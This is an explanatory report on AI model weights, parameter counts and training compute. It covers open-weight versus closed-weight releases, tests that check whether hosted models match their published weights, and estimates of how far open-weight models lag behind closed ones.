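# Transparency about AI model weights, parameter counts and training compute

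## Weights, parameters and training compute

Some companies that build AI models post the model itself online, as files that anyone can download. Some publish figures about it, such as its size and how much computation was used to train it, or describe the sort of text it learned from. Others, including the makers of the strongest models, do neither, and sell access to a model about which outsiders know little beyond its price and test results. Openness means access to the model itself, as when a company posts the files, and transparency means information about the model. People often confuse the two, partly because they use the word "open" for both, but a developer can offer either without the other.

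### Parameters and training

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long formula. It takes in text as numbers and predicts what comes next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula.

A very simple model can have just two parameters. For example, the formula price = a × area + b predicts the price of a flat from its floor area, and its parameters are a and b. Training is the procedure for finding their values. The computer starts with arbitrary values, predicts the price of a flat that has already sold, measures the error, and adjusts a and b slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with other flats until the two numbers stop changing much. The formula with those values is a trained model.

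Training a language model works in roughly the same way, but with billions of parameters instead of two. The computer uses the formula to predict the next piece of a text, then adjusts every parameter slightly so that the formula would give the piece that actually followed a higher probability. This first stage, called pre-training, uses most of the computation. In later stages, called post-training, developers adjust the same parameters further, for instance by rewarding good answers.

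Strictly speaking, weights are only some of a model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network, and counts "biases" as parameters too. In the price formula, a is a weight and b is a bias. Outside technical work, hardly anyone makes this distinction, and "the weights" means the full set of trained parameter values, stored as files that someone can use to run the model.

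In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2, a model it had trained and used the year before. According to xAI's *Grok 2* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the download consists of 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes. Files of this kind hold tables of numbers, each labeled with the part of the model it belongs to. They do not contain the text the model learned from or the program that trained it. Dell's copy of the xAI page lists the model at 269.5 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, a common storage format, that comes to 539 billion bytes, which is consistent with the size of the download. xAI tells users to run the model on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. That is enough only because the suggested command reduces each number to a single byte.

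The numbers are useless without the formula they belong to. Knowing that a is 4,000 and b is 20,000 doesn't help without also knowing that a multiplies the area. A language model's architecture is the layout of its formula, meaning which operations happen, in what order, and on how many numbers at once. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accordingly treats a model as the combination of the architecture, the parameters and the code for running it.

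### Tokens, active parameters and FLOP

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "untranslatable" might break into "un", "translat" and "able". The splits vary by model. Developers also count training text in tokens, and the totals are now in the trillions.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Part of the model is divided into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that it always uses and eight experts of 5 billion each, of which the router selects two. It would have 50 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active parameters, which are those that process any one token. All 50 billion must stay in memory because the next token may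 go to two different experts, but each token requires only as much computation as the 20 billion active parameters need.

The unit for counting that calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Working out a × area + b for one flat takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training compute is an amount of work, the total number of FLOP that went into training a model.)

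The price formula also gives the key to estimating training compute. A language model likewise needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so two FLOP. Training has to go further and work out which way to shift each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, four FLOP. Adding the two gives the rule of thumb that most of the field uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

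Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, applied the rule to its model Palmyra X5 in its answers for the *Writer Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Palmyra X5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and Writer trained it on 4 trillion tokens. Six times 50 billion active parameters times 4 trillion tokens is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writer says a layer-by-layer count would differ by only about 1 to 10 percent. The industry's largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 80 times as much, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the international report.

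Even a plain figure for compute needs a note of what it covers, because a company can honestly count compute in more than one way. Writer's figure of 1.2 × 10²⁴ for Palmyra X5 covers the final training run. When the company added the experiments that led up to it, such as trial runs on smaller versions and runs it stopped early, the total came to 3 × 10²⁵, 25 times as much.

### Three things to disclose

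A developer can disclose a model's weights, its basic properties (chiefly parameter count and architecture), and the compute, hardware and data used to train it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a recurring assessment led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven companies submitted reports with their own answers, and the researchers gathered public information for the other six. The Index covers the types of disclosure separately. One question is whether the weights are public, another is whether the company has disclosed basic properties such as size and architecture, and nine concern compute and its environmental impact.

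Releasing a model's weights reveals its size, whether or not the developer announces it, but almost nothing about how the developer made it. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters and work out much of the architecture from the shapes of the weight matrices. This is how a figure of 269.5 billion parameters can circulate for Grok 2 even though xAI's own page gives none. The files contain no record of how many tokens the model was trained on, where the text came from, or which chips were used.

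xAI released little besides the weights for Grok 2. The model's page has download instructions, a command for starting the model, a way to check that it answers with its own name, and a licence. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers release alongside their models, found no training code, no paper, and no information about data or hardware. Researchers can run, inspect and retrain Grok 2, but they can't learn from the release what xAI trained it on.

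Writer has not released the weights of Palmyra X5, so anyone who wants to use the model has to go through Writer or a company that hosts it. But Writer did give Stanford the parameter counts and the training compute. It also said that the final run took about four weeks on 512 GPUs, that 82 percent of the text was in English, and that the model cost roughly $7.5 million to build, including $6 million for compute. It withheld some other details, including the training code, the full architecture and the names of its main data sources.

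Writer reported these figures itself, and they are not entirely consistent. It describes the 512 chips in one answer as a mixture of Nvidia's A100 and the newer, faster H100, and in the next as all H100s. Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 340,000 chip-hours that Writer reports gives about 980 trillion operations per second per chip. That is close to the H100's rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, and training runs normally fall well short of the maximum. Writer may have trained in a less precise format, in which the chip is faster, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which, nor can they check the count of 456 billion parameters. The public has more facts about Palmyra X5 than about Grok 2, but it must take nearly all of them on trust, while it can verify the ones it has about Grok 2.

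### Closed-weight, open-weight and open-source models

A closed-weight model is one whose weights never leave the developer's control. Other people use it through a chatbot or an API, which lets outside software send text to the hosted model and receive its answers. Claude and GPT, the main models of Anthropic and OpenAI, are closed-weight, and so is Palmyra X5.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi as examples. The weights come with a licence that sets out how they may be used. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Moonshot AI requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. xAI's terms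 for Grok 2 are stricter and forbid using it to develop or train other large AI models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. Musk announced the release as open source despite this restriction.

A model released only as weights is not open source by the usual definition, however permissive its licence. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", all under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. As a compromise, developers need not release the training data, some of which they may have no right to share, but they must describe all of it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must list where to get whatever data is obtainable.

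Not everyone accepts the compromise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes continuing disagreement over which components a developer must release and whether any restrictions on use are compatible with the term. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), meeting in Paris in May, tried to avoid the argument by replacing the single label with four. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the full training data, while "Open Source AI" may substitute a description where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" means that the weights and the code to run them are released under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" means that they are released under a licence with restrictions. Grok 2 belongs under the last label. The labels are non-binding, and people commonly use "open-weight" for both of the last two.

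Some models do meet the stricter standard. Lambert names OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, both released with their data and code. They are mostly research tools. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. When a company or newspaper calls a leading model "open source", it is usually safer to read that as "open-weight".

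As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed-weight, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how large theirs are. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Every 2026 entry in Lambert's timeline of key releases, for example, comes from Moonshot AI or Z.ai, both Chinese developers. These models trail the strongest closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 93 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released at the start of December, is further behind.

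## What outsiders can do with released and withheld weights

### The files in a release

An open-weight release is usually a folder on Hugging Face or a similar site. The weights make up nearly all of its size. A large model's weights total hundreds of gigabytes, so developers split them across many files. The other files are small, but the model won't work without some of them.

Most weight files use a format called safetensors. Each file begins with a header, which lists in readable text the name of every table in the file, the type of number it holds, its shape and its position. The numbers follow the header. According to *Safetensors*, a page from PyTorch, whose software is widely used to build models, Hugging Face designed the format to replace an older one called pickle. A pickle file could contain code that ran on the user's computer when the file was loaded. A safetensors file holds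 only numbers and their labels, so people can open one from a stranger without that risk.

The configuration file is a short list of settings, such as the number of layers and, for a mixture-of-experts model, how many experts the router selects for each token. The software that runs the model uses these settings to apply the tables in the right order. It is usually a public library that works for many models, though developers with an unusual design sometimes add their own code to the folder.

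The tokenizer is the list of the model's tokens, with the rules for splitting text into them. Each token has a number. If "house" is number 4,512, the model looks up row 4,512 in its first table and uses the values in that row. With a different model's tokenizer, it would look up the wrong rows and produce nonsense.

The folder normally also has a licence and a model card, which is the developer's description of the model. Developers choose what to put in the card. Some give pages of test results and training details, while xAI's page for Grok 2 has little beyond instructions for starting the model. Developers that disclose anything about their training data or compute usually do so there or in a separate technical report. Readers have to take those statements on trust, because running the model does not confirm them.

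### Counting the parameters

Finding a model's parameter count only takes multiplying the dimensions of each table of weights and adding the results. A table with 3 rows and 4 columns holds 12 numbers, so it has 12 parameters. Some tables have more than two dimensions. The sample header on docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers, includes one with the shape 1 × 16 × 256, or 4,096 parameters.

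A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, represents each token as 512 numbers, and has ten layers. Each layer has four attention tables, which relate a token to the ones before it, and two feed-forward tables, which process each token separately.

| Tables | Shape of each | Number of tables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | 50,000 × 512 | 1 | 25,600,000 |
| Attention | 512 × 512 | 40 | 10,485,760 |
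| Feed-forward | 512 × 2,048 | 20 | 20,971,520 |
| Total | | 61 | 57,057,280 |

A real model has some other, much smaller tables that barely change the total.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a program can do this without downloading the model. The program requests only the headers, which takes a few small web requests even for a very large model. Hugging Face displays the result whether or not the developer has announced a figure.

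Calculating the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model also requires the configuration file. The weight tables show how many experts there are and how big each one is, but only the file lists how many the router uses at a time. People need that number to run the model, so the active count is in practice public too.

### What the files leave out

Outsiders can't work out training compute from the weights alone, because the files don't record the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion active parameters takes up the same space whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 20 trillion, but the rule of thumb for compute gives 6 × 10²² FLOP in the first case and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the second.

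Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a table of models with estimates of training compute where it has them. The May 2026 version lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 but has no estimate for its successor, Kimi K2.6, although anyone can download both models.

There is also no known way to recover a list of the training texts from the weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a passage it has memorized, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training text but little evidence of what else was. The weights contain neither the training code nor any trace of experiments and abandoned runs. For Writer's Palmyra X5, those experiments and abandoned runs took far more compute than the final run.

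### Running a model and using a service

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the practical benefits of having a model's weights. Users can run the model privately, so none of their data goes to the developer. A hospital, for example, could use it on patient records without sending them to anyone. Users can also adapt the model to a particular task, and they pay only for computing power.

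Outsiders who download a model's weights also have a version that stays the same for as long as someone keeps the files. The developer of a closed-weight model decides which version answers a request, and can change or retire it. A business's product may then suddenly behave differently, and researchers may be unable to repeat last year's experiment.

Weights also let researchers study a model's internal computation. Each layer produces intermediate numbers as the model processes text, and a researcher running the model can record these numbers, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Through an API, the researcher sees only the output text and, with some services, the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require the weights for this reason.

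The difference is less clear-cut for retraining. Some companies will retrain a closed-weight model on a customer's examples, but they decide what kinds of retraining to allow, and they keep the resulting weights. Users of an open-weight model can change any parameter by any method.

All of this requires suitable hardware. Grok 2 needs eight large GPUs, and newer models are often bigger. Many people therefore use open-weight models through an API too, from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that host other developers' models. These users have to trust the host to run the model it advertises.

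### Checking what a service runs

That trust is sometimes misplaced, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found in *Model Equality Testing* when they checked services offering Meta's Llama models. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers and one odd reply proves nothing. The researchers therefore compared many replies. They asked each service to continue snippets from 25 Wikipedia articles in five languages, about ten times per snippet. They also collected continuations from copies of the models that they ran themselves, using the weights Meta had published.

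They then lined up pairs of continuations and counted the positions at which the characters matched. If a service runs the same model as the reference copy, a reply from the service should match a reply from the copy about as often as two replies from the same source match each other. If the match rate between sources is clearly lower, they produce different distributions of text. For the smaller models, the researchers repeated the test with coding problems and general instructions.

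In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each is one model on one company's service) at nine companies. Eleven did not match Meta's weights. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version, and if at least half of ten repeated tests found a difference. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and most of Amazon's failed at least one. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's version about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

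Hosts often round the weights to less precise numbers to save memory, and they can make mistakes in setting a model up, so a mismatch isn't evidence of fraud. It doesn't always mean worse answers either. Endpoints that differed more in their text tended to differ more in their coding scores, but the relationship was only moderate. More troubling, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the output. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded the company, as the paper states.

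These results are more than two years old, and the companies may have changed their services since. But the method still works, because Meta released the weights and so gave everyone the same standard to compare against. Each test cost less than a dollar.

For a closed-weight model, the nearest substitute for the weights is the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test this way to unofficial resellers and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official service. But this approach can't show whether the official service is running the model that the developer tested and described. Users who saved old replies can compare them with new ones and detect that something has changed, but not what.

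For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the open-weight model and ran it on the agency's own cloud servers instead of using an outside host. CAISI used a version with 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

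### Gated, staged and restricted access

Many arrangements fall between a free download and a public API. Epoch AI's table, for example, has separate labels for weights with no restrictions on use, weights with some restrictions, and weights for non-commercial use only. Among closed-weight models, it separates those with an API from those available only through the developer's own website or app.

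With a gated download, the developer posts the weights but makes people log in, accept terms and sometimes wait for approval. This lets the developer control who gets the first copies, but gives it little control after that. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with an API and adding the weights later. In August 2026, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, while it completed safety work. Such a delay gives the developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for everyone.

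Access to a closed-weight model can also be narrower than a public API. Anthropic at first limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations that would use it to secure software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Outside testers sometimes get more access than paying customers, though they still receive no model files. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

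### Why a release is permanent

A developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse, ban a customer, strengthen its safeguards after someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. It gives up these options when it releases the weights, and AISI stresses that this is irreversible. Deleting the download page does not remove the copies people already have, which can run on private machines that nobody monitors. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

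A developer cannot take back model files once someone has downloaded them, so both researchers and criminals can count on keeping them.

Releasing a dangerous model is therefore harder to correct than withholding a harmless one. The developer can release a withheld model a few months later, although people who would have used it must do without it in the meantime. It can't reverse a release, even if it discovers the danger only afterward. This is a reason to test thoroughly before a release, but it doesn't show whether any particular model is too dangerous. A release adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable model, or soon will be able to, so the added risk depends largely on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

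### How far open-weight models lag

Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones mostly fall between two and ten months. Raschka arrived at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro by looking up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open-weight models lagged by four months on average between January and late May 2026.

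The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In July 2026, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Some of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the date on which researchers measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka reports both numbers. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of its study period, including the days between releases, when the lag grows.

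The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on how researchers define catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. In the spring of 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The results DeepSeek had published put it about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make the model look bad.

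*How far behind are open models* (2026) found the same pattern in a wider set of 17 benchmarks, including one run by the team that did the analysis. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. A likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI suspects that its own estimate of the lag is too short for the same reason.

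Private tests, by contrast, may make a model look weaker than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often use a third-party host rather than a Chinese developer's own API, and the host may run the model badly, as some of the Llama services may have. This can't explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. That makes the longer estimates more believable, at least for that model.

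AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two types of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

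The researchers don't agree on whether the lag is shrinking. By AISI's account, open-weight models are catching up in cyber, where it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of four months in general capability is slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. These findings can all be true, because they cover different skills and periods. But AISI's result came before any open-weight model had matched the jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI warns against assuming that open-weight models will match that jump as quickly.

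Most of these comparisons also leave out models that the public cannot use. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score privately before they released anything, and Epoch AI notes that they don't always release their most capable models. The best open-weight model therefore probably trails the best existing model by more than any of these figures.

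## Why no single number gives a model's size

No published number for a language model's size has all the advantages of mass as a measure of objects. Everyone measures mass in the same units, anyone with a scale can check it, and a heavier object is always harder to lift. Developers and journalists use at least five numbers for model size, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

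### Total parameters

A single figure for a model's size is usually its total parameter count. This total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and has some bearing on how much factual knowledge it holds. DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), attributes the smaller model's lower scores on factual knowledge to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one when DeepSeek gave it more time to reason.

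Anyone can check the total for an open-weight model, but they need to know what the developer counted. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models whose names give only the "backbone" parameters, which exclude the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. With those tables, the family's 7B model has 9.0 billion parameters, nearly 30 percent more than its name suggests. The tables make up less than 1 percent of the largest model's 379 billion parameters.

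*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential study of how models improve with scale, left the token tables out of its parameter counts, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 included them. The two studies disagreed about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to this difference in counting.

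A model's total parameter count doesn't show how much training it had. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 280 billion parameters for DeepMind's Gopher and 70 billion for its successor Chinchilla, but nearly the same training compute, roughly 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP each. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about four times as many tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

### Active parameters

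The number of active parameters gives a rough idea of how much computation each token takes, and so how fast and cheap the model is to run. It equals the total in a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, but can be a small fraction of the total in a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), because its router selects 16 of 896 experts.

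The active parameter count doesn't reflect the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has more active parameters than its predecessor, V3.2, but DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of preceding text it needs only 27 percent as much computation per token as V3.2, because the company redesigned how the model relates tokens to each other.

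Even the active count is not always one number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, gives it as "8B/16B". The count is also a poor guide to ability across generations. In DeepSeek's own tests, the newer model's base version performed on par with V4-Pro's, although V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, at least three times as many.

### File size

A model's file size is the disk space it needs, and roughly the memory. It depends on the number of parameters and how many bits each one takes up. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 1,342 gigabytes. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 1,250 gigabytes because it defines a gigabyte as 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes instead of a billion.

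Newer models often store each parameter in fewer bits. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, uses 4 bits per parameter for its experts and 8 for most of the rest. V4-Pro also uses 4 bits for its experts, so its 1.6 trillion parameters should take up somewhat more than 800 gigabytes. That is much less than a 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Users can also convert a model to fewer bits themselves, which shrinks the file without changing the parameter count.

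### Training tokens

The number of training tokens is only a rough measure of how much text a model processed in training, because the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta changed tokenizers between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the average token in a sample of English grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. A trillion tokens of English thus held about 24 percent more text for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens for a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Every other tokenizer in the report's comparison would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

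Both of Motif's figures are legitimate. The lower one is right for calculating compute, since the model runs once per token, and the higher one is fairer for comparing the amount of training text across models. Neither measures the quality of the text or how often the developer repeated it.

Token counts also don't reflect the size of the model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. That is more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but training Qwen3-1.7B took about a hundredth of the compute.

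### Training compute

Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training, and it is probably the best single predictor of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. Compute is a much weaker predictor of any particular skill, and the relationship changes over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Lawmakers still use compute to decide which models need extra oversight.

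The parameter method is the rule of thumb introduced earlier, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Two of the 6 FLOP go into the prediction, and the other four into working backward from the error. For each weight, the training program uses 2 FLOP to calculate how the error would change if the weight were slightly different. It uses 2 more to calculate how the error would change if the number coming into the weight were different, and passes that result back to the previous layer.

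If a developer freezes a weight, so that training never changes it, the program doesn't need to calculate how that weight affects the error, and the computation for that weight falls to 4 FLOP per token. Adjusting the weights adds little computation, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. The rule also leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

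The hardware method starts from the chips instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Real training runs usually achieve 20 to 60 percent of it, because chips are idle part of the time until data arrives or other chips finish. The peak also depends on the number format. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

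The hardware method counts everything that ran on the chips, whatever the training technique. That makes it useful for complicated training, but it can't separate activities that shared the same chips. It also misses computation on other companies' hardware, such as the computation used to generate text that a developer bought through an API.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two models from 2024, now of mainly historical interest, show how far the measures can diverge. Both came with unusually detailed reports. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

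6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. It used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each averaging around 400 trillion FLOP per second, or about 40 percent of its peak. At that rate the run would take about 67 days, a normal length for a large run.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion tokens:

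6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is therefore about 1.7 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B by total parameters, but more than eleven times smaller by training compute.

DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same peak speed. That is 9.6 billion chip-seconds. At a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could have done at most 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so 3.3 × 10²⁴ would mean they achieved 34 percent of their peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, they would have achieved 17 percent, slightly below the usual range.

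The check can catch a tenfold error but not a twofold one. That is enough to show that this training run used less compute than Llama's, because even if every chip had run continuously at its full 8-bit speed, the total would have been 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of Meta's figure.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent example, has about four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its pre-training took about a quarter of the compute. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion parameters active per token, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

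| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
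| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest model in the table is DeepSeek-V4-Pro by total parameters, Llama 3.1 405B by active parameters or compute, and Qwen3-8B by tokens. None of the columns shows which model is best. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the other open-weight models of its time, including Llama 3.1 405B.

### What counts as training compute

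The calculations above cover only pre-training, which used to take nearly all of the compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, puts pre-training's share at 90 to 99 percent while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Post-training took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, this stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model, and it raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. By 2025, compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. A single compute total doesn't separate reinforcement learning from pre-training, which matters if a FLOP of reinforcement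 learning adds more ability than a FLOP of pre-training.

It is also unclear which parts of reinforcement learning to count, since writing and grading answers takes computation but doesn't change any parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on the result, so counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the program produced the games for its own training and they would be much less useful to another model. *Thomson* (2026), the report on a model called Thomson 1, likewise counts the 32 GPUs that ran the grading models during each reinforcement-learning stage.

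Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, is more contentious. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how developers could use more, by having a model reason at length about each piece of text and then training its successor on the results. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out, because other developers can reuse synthetic text just as they reuse text by people, and because an auditor may not be able to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. But they acknowledge that the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model. The Commission's guidelines do count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds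 in new regulatory guidelines*.

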